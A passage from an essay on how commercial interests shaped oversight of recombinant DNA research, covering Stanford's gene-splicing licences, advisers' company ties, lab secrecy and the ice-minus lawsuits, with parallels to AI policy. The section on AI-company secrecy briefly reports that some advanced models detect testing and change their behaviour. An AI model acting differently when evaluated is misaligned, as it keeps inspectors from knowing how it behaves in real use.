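The Bayh–Dole Act replaced this patchwork of permissions with a general right for universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses. Reimers, who lobbied for it, emphasises that universities no longer had to negotiate with each agency. That made patenting easier but probably reduced the agencies' bargaining power. In 1978, Fredrickson could ask for a safety condition because Stanford's rights depended on a contract that either side could end with thirty days' notice.

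The contract's provision on public health and safety would not have helped. The government could use it to make Stanford license more companies if health or safety required it, for example if one company were holding back a vaccine, but could not use it to take a licence away from a careless company.

### The licences

Stanford could not realistically sell licences until it had a patent, because companies would not pay for a method they could use for free. Kramer (1981) reported in *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents* that universities and companies had been using the method without charge until Stanford announced its terms in the summer of 1981. Genentech, Eli Lilly, DuPont and several other companies had reviewed drafts of the agreement. Those that signed by 15 December received favourable terms.

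Universities usually gave one company an exclusive licence so that the company would risk money on an undeveloped invention. Genentech asked for exclusive rights to make all polypeptides, the class of molecules that includes insulin. Reimers refused because he wanted every company in the industry to take a licence.

The early royalty was 0.5% on a finished product, such as a hormone, and 10% on a modified organism sold to another company. Suppose that a company sold $100 million of a hormone in a year:

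1. It owed Stanford 0.5%, or $500,000.
2. Stanford kept 15% of this, or $75,000, for managing the patents.
3. After deducting its expenses, Stanford split the remaining $425,000 equally with the University of California. With no expenses, each would receive $212,500.

A company that sold the organism itself would owe the same $500,000 on sales of only $5 million. The higher rate made sense because Stanford was unsure whether its first patent covered the hormone as well as the bacterium that made it.

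These small percentages added up over the life of the patents, which expired in December 1997. Stanford University's *OTL overview* gives the total as $255 million, and Page's *The Making of a Licensing Legend* reports 468 licensed companies and more than $250 million in royalties. The money came slowly at first. The National Library of Medicine's *Cohen/Boyer patent information, 1986* shows about $1.4 million by August 1982 and roughly $700,000 in each of the next two years, together about 1% of the final total.

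Reimers had first drafted a strict safety clause that would have required companies to follow the NIH Guidelines and send the government evidence that they were doing so. But the NIH did not want to be a regulator, so Stanford softened the wording. Reimers, speaking from memory in 1997, thought the final version said that companies would make efforts to follow the rules, "or something like that". The assurance that Fredrickson had asked for in 1978 was only a promise, and this wording sounds weaker still.

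Neither Reimers nor Yi mentions any case in which Stanford refused or cancelled a licence because a company was careless. Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled how anyone used the technique, and cites the UCSF breach as an example. That example is weak because the breach happened in 1977, almost four years before Stanford had a patent, and at a university that already had to follow the NIH Guidelines. The lack of any known enforcement over the next seventeen years is stronger evidence for Yi's view.

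### Disclosure, investment and unused leverage

Patents can help oversight because applicants have to explain publicly how their inventions work. Companies told the NIH that without patents they would rely more on trade secrets. Stanford also opened its correspondence with the Patent Office to the public, which the law did not require. But Cohen and Boyer had already published their method, and a patent on it could not reveal what a licensee was growing or how carefully. Patents could also give scientists a reason to delay publication, since many countries required them to apply for a patent before publishing.

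Patents also have a mixed effect on investment. A company that might spend years developing a drug had good reason to want a patent on it, and the Chakrabarty decision made such patents more secure. The Cohen–Boyer patents were different, because anyone could buy a licence and companies had formed around the technique long before they needed one. Reimers admitted that such licensing was in a way "just applying a tax".

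To collect that tax, Stanford hired a Washington law firm in case of litigation and obtained a legal opinion that a federal trade commission could block imports made with its method. A Genentech lawyer later summed up the message to companies as "either take a license or get your socks sued off". Stanford could therefore put real pressure on companies, but it prepared to do so to secure payment, not to enforce safety.

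Stanford's wish for income, which the commercial capture reading would blame, was part of the reason for this, because refusing a licence meant losing royalties. Stanford also had little bargaining power. Several companies told Reimers they would have gone to court rather than pay a higher royalty, and a burdensome safety clause might have provoked the same response. But the NIH's refusal to check compliance probably mattered more, since Reimers had been willing to ask companies for evidence and Stanford had no inspectors of its own.

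Even a strict license clause would have come too late to have much effect. Companies did not begin signing licenses until the second half of 1981, and by then the NIH had exempted most work with E. coli K-12 from its guidelines. Stanford had no patent to license during the years when people were most worried about the hazards and companies had most to gain from ignoring the rules.

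## Scientists who held company shares while advising on risk

Some biologists who advised officials on the dangers of recombinant DNA also worked for companies that hoped to profit from it. They and people with no stake in a company reached similar conclusions about the risk at about the same time, so it is hard to show that company ties changed anyone's estimate of it. In the commercial capture reading, the ties still help to explain why the rules became weaker. They may have had more influence on opinions about who should oversee the research. They are most worrying when a shareholder also explains the risk to the people who will bear it, as happened in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

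### How common company ties became

Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who had sat on the Cambridge review board, spent years counting scientists' ties to biotechnology companies. An early count, published in 1991, found that more than a third of the biomedical scientists in the National Academy of Sciences had formal links to such companies.

In 1996 Krimsky and his colleagues published a study of scientific articles in 14 leading journals. They looked for financial interests among the first and last authors, usually the person who did most of the work and the head of the laboratory. The sample was 789 articles, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tainted Science?*. In 34% of them, at least one of these authors was an academic with a financial interest in the research, and almost none of those articles mentioned it (The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*).

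A later survey covered life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most NIH funding. Of the almost 2,100 who replied, nearly 53% reported some relationship with industry in the previous three years, most often as consultants (Medical Xpress, 2009). The share with industry research funding fell from 28% in 1995 to 20% in 2006.

Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, examined the 20-member advisory committee that wrote the National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. Six members had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose, according to GMWatch's *Six out of 20 panel members failed to disclose financial conflicts*. Tim Schwab had a non-financial interest in the subject himself, because he worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against such crops.

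None of these counts shows that a tie changed what someone wrote. To judge that, it helps to know what the person thought before the tie began, what people without ties concluded, and whether the person had other reasons for the opinion.

### Stanley Cohen and the Kennedy bill

Stanley Cohen, the co-inventor of gene splicing, began advising Cetus in 1975 after Joshua Lederberg, who already advised the company, introduced him. Cetus was then looking for new antibiotics and did no recombinant DNA work, but Cohen and its other advisers urged it to start. In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, Cohen (2009) recalls that he tried to persuade its managers to make human growth hormone in bacteria, but they thought the market was too small.

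During the same years Cohen became a prominent opponent of federal legislation, which would have bound companies such as Cetus. He told a Senate hearing that lawmakers should not restrict research based on conjecture. He also designed an experiment to answer the charge that gene splicing was unnatural. Shing Chang, a researcher in his laboratory, used bacteria with a plasmid in which part of an antibiotic resistance gene was reversed. A few of the bacteria became resistant, which could happen only if a restriction enzyme cut the piece out inside the living cell and the cell joined it back in the opposite direction.

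In September 1977, about two months before publication, Cohen sent the results to Donald Fredrickson at the NIH and to Larry Horowitz, an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy. Horowitz consulted other scientists, who found the results persuasive, and Kennedy cited them when he withdrew support for his bill. Cohen then refused to show the paper to journalists until it came out, a decision he later called foolish.

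The microbiologist Richard Novick reportedly objected that the conditions were too artificial to occur in nature. Cohen replied that the event was rare and that he had only needed to show it was possible. More seriously, the experiment provided little evidence about safety. Even if bacteria sometimes rearrange their own DNA in this way, it does not follow that every combination of genes is harmless.

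Cohen had a commercial interest in defeating the bill, but he also had other reasons to oppose it. The NIH rules had delayed one of his experiments by more than a year, and he had voted against the Asilomar statement in February 1975, the year he joined Cetus. He decided not to start a company partly because it would have damaged his credibility as an opponent of legislation, and he carefully followed the NIH rules for the same reason. In 1981, after the threat of a law had passed, he and three other scientists founded a Cetus subsidiary. He also held some Cetus stock during the 1980s.

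Cohen's opinions probably did not come from his tie to Cetus, though it may have strengthened them. Other scientists could check his experiment, and Horowitz asked several to do so before Kennedy acted. Lederberg, the other Cetus adviser, submitted the paper to the journal, but independent reviewers approved it.

### The proposal to make the NIH Guidelines voluntary

In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal from the scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the NIH Guidelines voluntary. It would have lowered containment for most experiments and removed all penalties for breaking the rules, as Johnson describes.

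Friedman, who founded the early biotechnology company Collaborative Research, writes in *The Original, Original Biotech* that Baltimore sat on its board and chaired its scientific advisory board for ten years. It is not clear whether those years included 1981 or how many shares he owned.

The proposal would mainly have benefited university scientists, and Baltimore was also one of them. Companies had less to gain because the Guidelines were already voluntary for them. Lower containment levels would still have helped companies that followed the Guidelines, and looser rules for university research would have helped companies that sponsored it.

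The proposal then went through several stages:

1. **Working group.** The RAC set up a group to review the Guidelines. It met in June and July 1981 and did not agree that they should become voluntary.
2. **Compromise.** In September Baltimore offered a new version that drew on the group's suggestions. The RAC changed it further and published it for comment in December. This version no longer prohibited any experiments, and only warned against copying toxin genes or giving organisms new kinds of drug resistance.
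3. **Alternative.** Three days later the NIH published a proposal from Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group. It simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money, and some experiments still needed approval in advance.
4. **Vote.** In February 1982 the RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3.

Paul Berg had supported Baltimore and Campbell, arguing that society did not impose such requirements on research with viruses, some of which were known to be dangerous. Berg had helped found the company DNAX in 1980, so he was not disinterested either. But he had drafted his update on the lack of evidence of harm two years earlier, in February 1978.

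### What people without shares concluded

Defenders of these scientists argue that anyone who understood the new technique was bound to attract offers from companies, so excluding people with ties would have excluded the experts. This argument is less convincing for the 1970s than for later decades. Cohen says that consulting was still unusual in biology in 1975, although many scientists who objected to patents at the time were founding companies within two years. Even in the later survey, almost half of life scientists reported no recent ties, so a committee could have found qualified members among them.

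The defenders make a stronger case when they point out that people without company ties also came to think the risk was low. The experts at Falmouth agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless in June 1977, when there were still few gene-splicing companies to own shares in. Earlier that year, the Cambridge review board, whose members were not biologists, had also recommended allowing the research.

The RAC had repeatedly lowered containment levels, so most members evidently agreed that the risk was smaller than people had feared, but their vote showed that they still wanted the rules to bind universities. Someone could accept the evidence about K-12 and still disagree with Baltimore about who should have the final say. Company ties could more easily have influenced a scientist's answer to that question, because no experiment could settle it. An ordinary dislike of paperwork could have done the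 same, and the surviving record does not distinguish between the two influences.

### Jesse Gelsinger and James Wilson

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that can let poisonous ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs kept his condition under control. In 1999, at 18, he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was meant to find a suitable dose, so he did not expect to benefit much himself, but he hoped it would help others (*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*).

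The researchers attached a working copy of the gene to an adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, which was supposed to carry it into Gelsinger's liver. Gelsinger died of multiple organ failure on 17 September 1999, four days after the treatment. His father, Paul, wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that nobody had warned them that monkeys had died in an earlier trial.

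James Wilson directed Penn's gene therapy institute and was the trial's sponsor, the person formally responsible for it. He also owned shares in Genovo, a company he had founded that stood to gain from the results. The *Wall Street Journal* later valued his shares at $13.5 million, though Wilson says he made much less. According to *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, Penn's internal documents had implied a value of about $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement.

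The family sued, alleging that Penn was also due to receive part of Genovo and that Gelsinger did not know the extent of these interests when he agreed to take part (*Legal liabilities in research*). The family settled for an undisclosed sum in November 2000, and the FDA moved to disqualify Wilson from clinical research soon afterwards (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000).

In a separate case, the federal government alleged that the researchers had failed to stop the trial when serious side effects appeared and had not made the dangers clear to volunteers (Progress Educational Trust). It also alleged false statements between July 1998 and September 1999. In 2005 Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, which had taken part in the study, agreed to pay $514,622 (University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With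 Teen's Death*). Penn, Wilson and the others did not admit the allegations and maintained that they had acted lawfully, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*.

Because both cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether Wilson's shares had affected his judgement. Wilson was one of the best-known gene therapy researchers in the world, and a scientist with no shares might have continued the trial for the sake of reputation. But Wilson's conflict of interest was far more direct than Cohen's or Baltimore's. The trial's outcome could raise or lower the company's value, and Gelsinger depended on the research team to tell him the risks, whereas the senators Cohen had to persuade were also hearing from his opponents.

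### Disclosure, recusal and lay members

The most common remedy has been disclosure. In 1984 the *New England Journal of Medicine* became the first leading medical journal to require researchers to declare their company ties when publishing original research. *The Lancet* and others followed, as Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind* notes. The practice spread slowly, and Krimsky's study still found almost no declarations in 1996. Disclosure leaves the financial interest in place, and readers have to guess how much to discount the advice.

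Recusal goes further by removing the person from the decision. The *New England Journal of Medicine* barred people with conflicts from writing reviews and commentaries, where an author's judgement matters more than in a report of an experiment. Recusal works only for interests that the rules recognise, so a rule limited to financial ties would have covered Wilson's shares but not his ambition. When the NIH revised its conflict rules for medical research, the health department declined to extend them beyond financial ties (*Is it Really All about the Money?*).

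The NIH also brought in people from outside biology. Talbot recounts that in 1976 the RAC itself asked for its first two lay members, a professor of government and a bioethicist. Six more non-biologists joined in December 1978. Lay members such as the lawyer Patricia King questioned the RAC's dealings with industry, and the enlarged committee kept the rules mandatory in 1982. But the scientists on the RAC also had many votes, so it is hard to know how much difference the lay members made.

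Universities wrote rules too. In March 1982 the presidents of Stanford, Harvard and three other universities met company executives at Pajaro Dunes, in California, to discuss commercial ties. They agreed on some general principles but left each university to set its own policy on conflicts of interest. This could fail, as it did at Penn, which approved Wilson's stake in Genovo and allegedly expected a stake of its own. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, joined calls to bar researchers from holding almost any such shares.

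### David Sacks and American AI policy

The best-documented AI counterpart is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in both industries. American law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can grant a waiver. On 5 March 2025 it gave Sacks one for policies affecting the digital asset industry as a whole (The Lever). Sacks said he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began (Fortune, 2025).

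Outsiders could not check the facts behind the waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. In another letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained that the White House had let Sacks keep investments in AI as well as cryptocurrency, and asked whether he had stayed past the time limit for his temporary post.

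In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to limit states' power to regulate AI. The NPR host Steve Inskeep, introducing a report by Bobby Allyn, called Sacks the order's architect. Fewer state rules could benefit companies Craft invests in, but this does not prove that Sacks supported the order for that reason, and Trump also wanted a single national policy. Sacks's advice faced fewer checks than Baltimore's had in 1982. Baltimore had to put his proposal to a committee, which published it for comment and voted it down, while Trump could act on Sacks's advice at once.

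Sacks's post ended when he reached its limit of 130 days' service (AI Directory), but he still has an official role in science policy. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) listed him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. It also listed Craft's investments in the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril.

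## Whether commercial money made molecular biology more secretive

University biologists with commercial ties were more secretive than their colleagues, but much of the secrecy came from competition to publish first, which predates the biotechnology industry. Patents seem to have stopped very few academics from doing research. There is little direct evidence that secrecy made laboratories more dangerous, although it made it harder for outsiders to judge their safety.

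By the late 1970s, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, complaints about how regulation and academic patents were affecting laboratory life increasingly overshadowed worries about biological hazards. The complaints covered three separate problems: scientists publishing results late, refusing to send colleagues the data or materials behind them, and avoiding lines of research because someone else held a patent.

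### Late publication

Companies that paid for university research often wanted to apply for patents before the results were published. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that over 80% of life science companies that funded university research sometimes required academics to keep results secret until a patent application had been filed. A delay of a few weeks does little harm, but in a fifth of the arrangements that the NIH reviewed, the company could hold up publication for more than six months.

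A scientist who delayed publication could also lose credit for the work. Philip Leder of Harvard, who had funding from DuPont and the NIH, developed the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to be prone to cancer. He delayed his paper while he applied for a patent, and two rivals published four months before him and got the scientific credit. Harvard and DuPont got the patent. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh 2008) points out that the rivals also had industry funding but did not apply for a patent.

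David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher, led the early surveys of how common such secrecy was. For *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986), Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industry money published more than those without it, but they were also much more likely to say their work had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. In a companion survey of 106 biotechnology companies, 41% of those with university research ties had obtained at least one trade secret from those ties, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986) suggests that the risk to openness may have been greater with small companies.

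Blumenthal and his colleagues did not claim that industry money caused the secrecy. Companies may have sought out scientists whose work already had commercial value, and those scientists would have had more reason to keep their results secret whoever funded them.

In a larger survey in the 1990s, Blumenthal (1997) wrote to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding, and 2,167 replied. About 20% of respondents had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results.

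Scientists who were commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds of such a delay. If 10% of scientists with no commercial activity had delayed a paper, for example, about 26% of the commercially active group would have done so. Having a research relationship with a company made much less difference, with an odds ratio of 1.34. Whether scientists were trying to sell something themselves seems to have mattered more than whether a company was paying for the work.

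In a later survey that Cohen and Walsh describe, 7% of academic biomedical researchers had delayed a paper by more than a month in the previous two years to protect its commercial value. Another 4% had decided not to publish a result for that reason. These figures are lower than Blumenthal's, but Blumenthal also counted delays with no commercial motive and covered a longer period, so the difference does not show that secrecy had declined.

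### Refused requests

Biologists often cannot repeat or extend an experiment from the published paper alone. They may need the original mouse, cell line or purified protein, which can take months to recreate. Eric Campbell, a colleague of Blumenthal's, and others asked geneticists how often they had failed to get such materials after publication. They surveyed scientists at the 100 universities with the most NIH funding, and 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists responded, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002).

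Some 47% of geneticists who had asked another academic for information, data or materials were refused at least once in three years, but only 10% of all requests failed. If refusals were random, a geneticist who made six requests would have had a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Campbell and Bendavid note that 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

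Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing a request themselves. Among those who had deliberately withheld something, 80% said it took too much effort to supply, 64% said they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own.

In 2005, Walsh, Cohen and Charlene Cho published a survey of 414 researchers in university, government and non-profit laboratories. Nineteen per cent had not received the material they most recently asked for. Among genomics researchers the figure was 18%, compared with 10% in Campbell's survey a few years earlier, though the two teams asked slightly different questions. Each year, one scientist in nine abandoned a project because a request for materials or information was refused or went unanswered.

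Requests for research materials are easy to refuse because the person asking needs the owner's help. The owner of a cell line can ignore the email, whereas sharing the line means growing a copy and mailing it. Cohen and Walsh therefore find it impressive that about four-fifths of requests succeeded.

### Research that patents may have prevented

In the 1990s some legal scholars began to warn of an "anticommons", in which so many people own rights to pieces of knowledge that nobody can get all the permissions needed to use them. The fear was plausible in genetics, because by 2005 nearly 20% of human genes had at least one American patent associated with them.

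The 2005 survey found almost no sign that patents were blocking academic research. Only 1% of academics had delayed a project because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned one. Asked why they had never started projects they had considered, 62% cited lack of funding, 29% cited too much competition, and only 3% cited patents. Walsh, Cho and Cohen also questioned 93 scientists who worked on three commercially valuable proteins. Even in this group, only 3% had stopped a project because of a patent, but 30% had failed to get the last material they requested.

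One reason is that only 5% of academics regularly checked whether a patent covered their work. Patent owners also seldom had much to gain by suing them, and might even benefit from the infringement. For example, Human Genome Sciences held a patent on CCR5, a protein on the surface of cells, when NIH researchers working without a licence discovered the protein's role in HIV infection. The company welcomed the discovery because it made the patent more valuable.

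Patents had more effect on medical tests, which laboratories sell. Cohen and Walsh cite one survey in which 25% of clinical laboratories had abandoned at least one genetic test because of patents, and another in which 30% had dropped or never developed a test for haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which iron builds up in the body.

Surveys also miss scientists who left a crowded field without thinking of patents as the reason. Economists have therefore looked for cases where ownership of a discovery changed while the discovery stayed the same.

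Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied 340 papers from the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, 169 of which described discoveries that later received an American patent. The patent came 37.5 months after the paper on average, so other scientists could typically read and use a discovery for about three years before anyone had a patent on it. Murray and Stern compared citations before and after the grant, using the papers without patents to account for how citations normally rise and fall with age. Citations fell by 9 to 17% after a patent was granted, and the gap widened over time.

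Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. The public project put all its data online, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, Celera controlled the data on 1,682 genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone who agreed to Celera's terms could view the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Nobody could redistribute it, and companies needed a licence to develop products from it.

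Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that by 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had targeted medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with. To account for this, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that publications increased as soon as a gene became public. Williams also compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand, but knowledge about the later group still lagged years afterwards. Williams estimates the overall loss of research and products at 20 to 30%, but notes that competition from Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the genome.

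**Gene patents.** Earlier work suggested that patents and similar rights might deter 30% or more of follow-on innovation, according to *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) used two methods and found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation on average. The first method compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications. The second relied on which examiner handled each application, because some examiners approve more than others, as the patent scholar Ouellette explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation* (2015). If chance largely determines who gets a lenient examiner, it also helps determine which genes are patented.

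These results can be reconciled. Murray and Stern counted citations, and a scientist who uses a patented discovery without permission may not want to reveal that by citing it. The journal they studied also publishes work close to commercial use, where patents matter more.

The two studies of genes probably differ because they examined different kinds of ownership. Celera used contracts, which people had to accept before they could see the data, whereas a patent owner has to find out about an infringement and then go to court. This fits the survey evidence that scientists are good at withholding what they physically control and bad at enforcing patents. The explanation is incomplete, because academics could use Celera's data without paying. The ban on passing the data on and Celera's pending patent applications, most of which failed, may have discouraged them.

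### Money or rivalry?

Scientists hid their work long before the biotechnology industry existed. Galileo announced discoveries as anagrams so that he could prove he had been first without helping his rivals. In the 1960s, secrecy about unpublished work was already common in experimental biology. According to research cited by Cohen and Walsh, it had increased by the 1990s, especially in experimental biology but also in physics and mathematics. Commercial money is unlikely to explain the increase in mathematics.

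The 2005 survey also supports rivalry as a cause. Scientists were less likely to share materials when more laboratories were competing with them to publish. Cohen and Walsh suggest that large public grants from the NIH may also encourage scientists to withhold materials, because the winner of one race is better placed to win the next grant.

Scientists in the same survey who had a history of commercial activity refused more requests even after the researchers adjusted for the number of competitors, so rivalry does not explain all the refusals. In Blumenthal's survey, commercially active scientists had 2.45 times the odds of refusing to share results, after adjustment for how much they published. Campbell's geneticists seldom had to admit to a commercial motive when they could cite the effort involved or a student's career, which were more respectable reasons, so their answers may understate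 the influence of money.

The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* quotes Walsh as blaming secrecy on a combination of competition and commercial interests rather than on patents as such, which seems right. Competition and commercial interests are hard to separate because the scientists with the most rivals were often also the ones with something to sell, and a company gave them a second reason to stay ahead. Money seems to have strengthened an existing habit of secrecy. But scientists' concern about competition also grew between the 1960s and the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in secrecy money caused.

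### What secrecy hid about safety

These surveys counted late papers and refused requests, not accidents. How quickly a laboratory publishes doesn't show how carefully it handles its waste. The UCSF team that broke the NIH rules in 1977, a university group with federal money, published its insulin work quickly but kept quiet about the breach.

Secrecy could affect safety more directly if it kept evidence of danger from people who needed it. Blumenthal's list of reasons for delay included slowing the spread of unwelcome results, which might include a side effect or a failed safety test. The 20% figure combines all the reasons, so it does not show how often results were delayed for this one. Refusals to share materials also prevent other scientists from checking whether an organism is as harmless as its maker believes. Scientists may refuse for noncommercial reasons too. Cohen and Walsh mention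 Chinese scientists who became reluctant to share avian flu samples because they felt that foreigners had denied them credit for earlier ones.

Unlike rival scientists, regulators needed to know what a company was growing, in what quantity and with what precautions, and scientific papers would have included little of this anyway. *University/Industry Relationships*, a chapter in a 1984 report for Congress, explains that companies often kept research materials as trade secrets because developing a product was risky and expensive. The NIH's closed meetings protected those secrets, but because fewer experts attended, the RAC was less likely to notice a hazard that an applicant had left out.

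Neighbours knew even less unless local law gave their officials access. In Cambridge, permits and inspections let city officials see inside a company's laboratory, although the company could still keep its production methods from competitors. Officials in a town with no ordinance had no such access, however much the laboratory's scientists published.

Patents were a poor substitute, because they described an invention but not how carefully anyone was using it. They also came late, because the Patent Office then published applications only when it granted the patent, which usually took two to four years according to Murray and Stern.

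The evidence therefore supports the commercial capture reading better on oversight than on accidents. Trade secrecy reduced what the NIH and the public could see. Nobody has traced an injury from recombinant DNA work in this period to that secrecy, though an injury inside a secretive company would also have been harder to trace.

### Secrecy in AI companies

AI companies also have trade secrets, but disclosing them may achieve less than it would have in biotechnology. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and argues that what prevents outsiders from judging AI systems changes as the systems become more capable.

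COMPAS is at the simple end. Some American courts use this commercial program to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its owner keeps the method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify how it worked, but let judges keep using it if they received written warnings about its limitations. Rost thinks compulsory disclosure would solve much of this problem, because anyone with statistical training could then assess the program.

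The most advanced models are harder to assess. Some can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an inspector with the complete model and its training records might still not know what it will do in ordinary use. A biologist who obtained a company's bacterium could grow it and test it for a toxin without the inspection affecting the result. Rost's comparison is limited because it rests on one person's ratings of six cases. The weakest institutions also oversee the most capable systems in it, so the difficulty may come partly from the institutions.

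AI companies can also defend some secrecy as a safety measure. A detailed method for removing a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model, and so might its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But secrecy also protects a company from competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more. Cambridge's inspections suggest a partial test. A company that withholds something from the public only because it is dangerous should be willing to show it to an inspector bound to confidentiality. The company might reply that inspectors can leak, much as biotechnology companies feared that the NIH would have to release their papers. The risk of leaks justifies protecting the information well, but it is a weak reason to refuse inspection altogether.

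## The ice-minus field trials and the courts as a check on companies

When outsiders have no right to inspect an experiment, a lawsuit can sometimes force someone to explain it. In the 1980s the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington, sued to stop the first outdoor tests of genetically engineered bacteria. His suit delayed a university experiment because the NIH had barely considered what the bacteria might do if they spread. The same argument could not stop a company, since companies did not need the NIH's permission. Pesticide law and a county government restrained the company involved far more than the federal courts did.

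### A bacterium without its ice gene

Water on a leaf can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing unless something gives ice crystals a place to start. Some strains of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common leaf bacterium, make a protein that does this. In 1982 Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that removing one gene stopped the bacteria from making the protein, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*.

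The altered strain became known as "ice-minus". It protects a plant only by taking the place of the ordinary bacteria, so growers have to apply it before those bacteria settle. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a company in Oakland, California, developed its own version, called Frostban. According to the EPA (1985), AGS hoped Frostban would prevent frost on strawberry blossoms down to −5°C.

Ice-minus seemed a low-risk choice for a first release because it had no added foreign gene and bacteria without the ice protein already occur in nature. But Lindow and a colleague, Nickolas Panopoulos, had told the NIH that their strain would be more stable and competitive than mutants made with chemicals. Those traits would make it a better product, but they also meant that the harmlessness of other mutants was weaker evidence of its safety.

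### From the RAC to the courtroom

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 had banned any deliberate release of recombinant organisms, but from 1978 the NIH director could grant exceptions. Lindow and Panopoulos needed one because their university received NIH money. In September 1982 they applied to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans with ice-minus bacteria at six sites. RAC members raised concerns about the number of sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall. The committee backed the plan by only seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. The scientists then proposed a single site, which the RAC supported by 19 votes to none in April 1983 and the director approved on 1 June.

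The NIH had invited public comments on the original proposal and received none. In September 1983, however, Rifkin's foundation and several other plaintiffs sued. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but it must write a full impact statement if the effects may be significant. It must also show the public its reasoning, though the act does not forbid harmful projects.

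The NIH had written neither document for the California experiment. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the experiment on 16 May, about a week before it was due to start. He also barred the NIH from approving any other release by the institutions it funded. He said he was not competent to settle the scientific questions, and ruled only on whether the NIH had examined them properly.

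### What the appeals court upheld

In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) kept half of Sirica's order:

- **Upheld:** the ban on the California experiment until the NIH completed an adequate environmental assessment.
- **Vacated:** the ban on NIH approval of other releases. The NIH did not yet have to write a general impact statement covering all such experiments, but it had to consider whether one was necessary.

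The judges objected most strongly to how the RAC had dealt with the spread of the bacteria. Its minutes covered the subject in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but that few would survive. Nobody had considered what the survivors might do, although the NIH had identified this kind of spread as a hazard in its own impact statement on the 1976 Guidelines. The court firmly rejected the government lawyers' argument that the NIH's only mistake was failing to title a document "Environmental Assessment".

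Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result, though he could see why experts would think the experiment harmless. He complained that the foundation had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and then delayed the work by suing. The complaint is fair, because an earlier objection might have made the lawsuit unnecessary. But the NIH had a duty to consider the experiment's effects whether or not anyone asked it to.

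### Why a private trial could escape

The environmental statute applies only to federal agencies, so the court needed several steps to reach the university:

1. The university took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so it needed NIH approval to release the bacteria.
2. That approval was a federal action, and the NIH had to study its environmental effects first.
3. The NIH had not done so adequately, which made the approval invalid.
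4. The university could not lawfully proceed without a valid approval, so a court could stop it.

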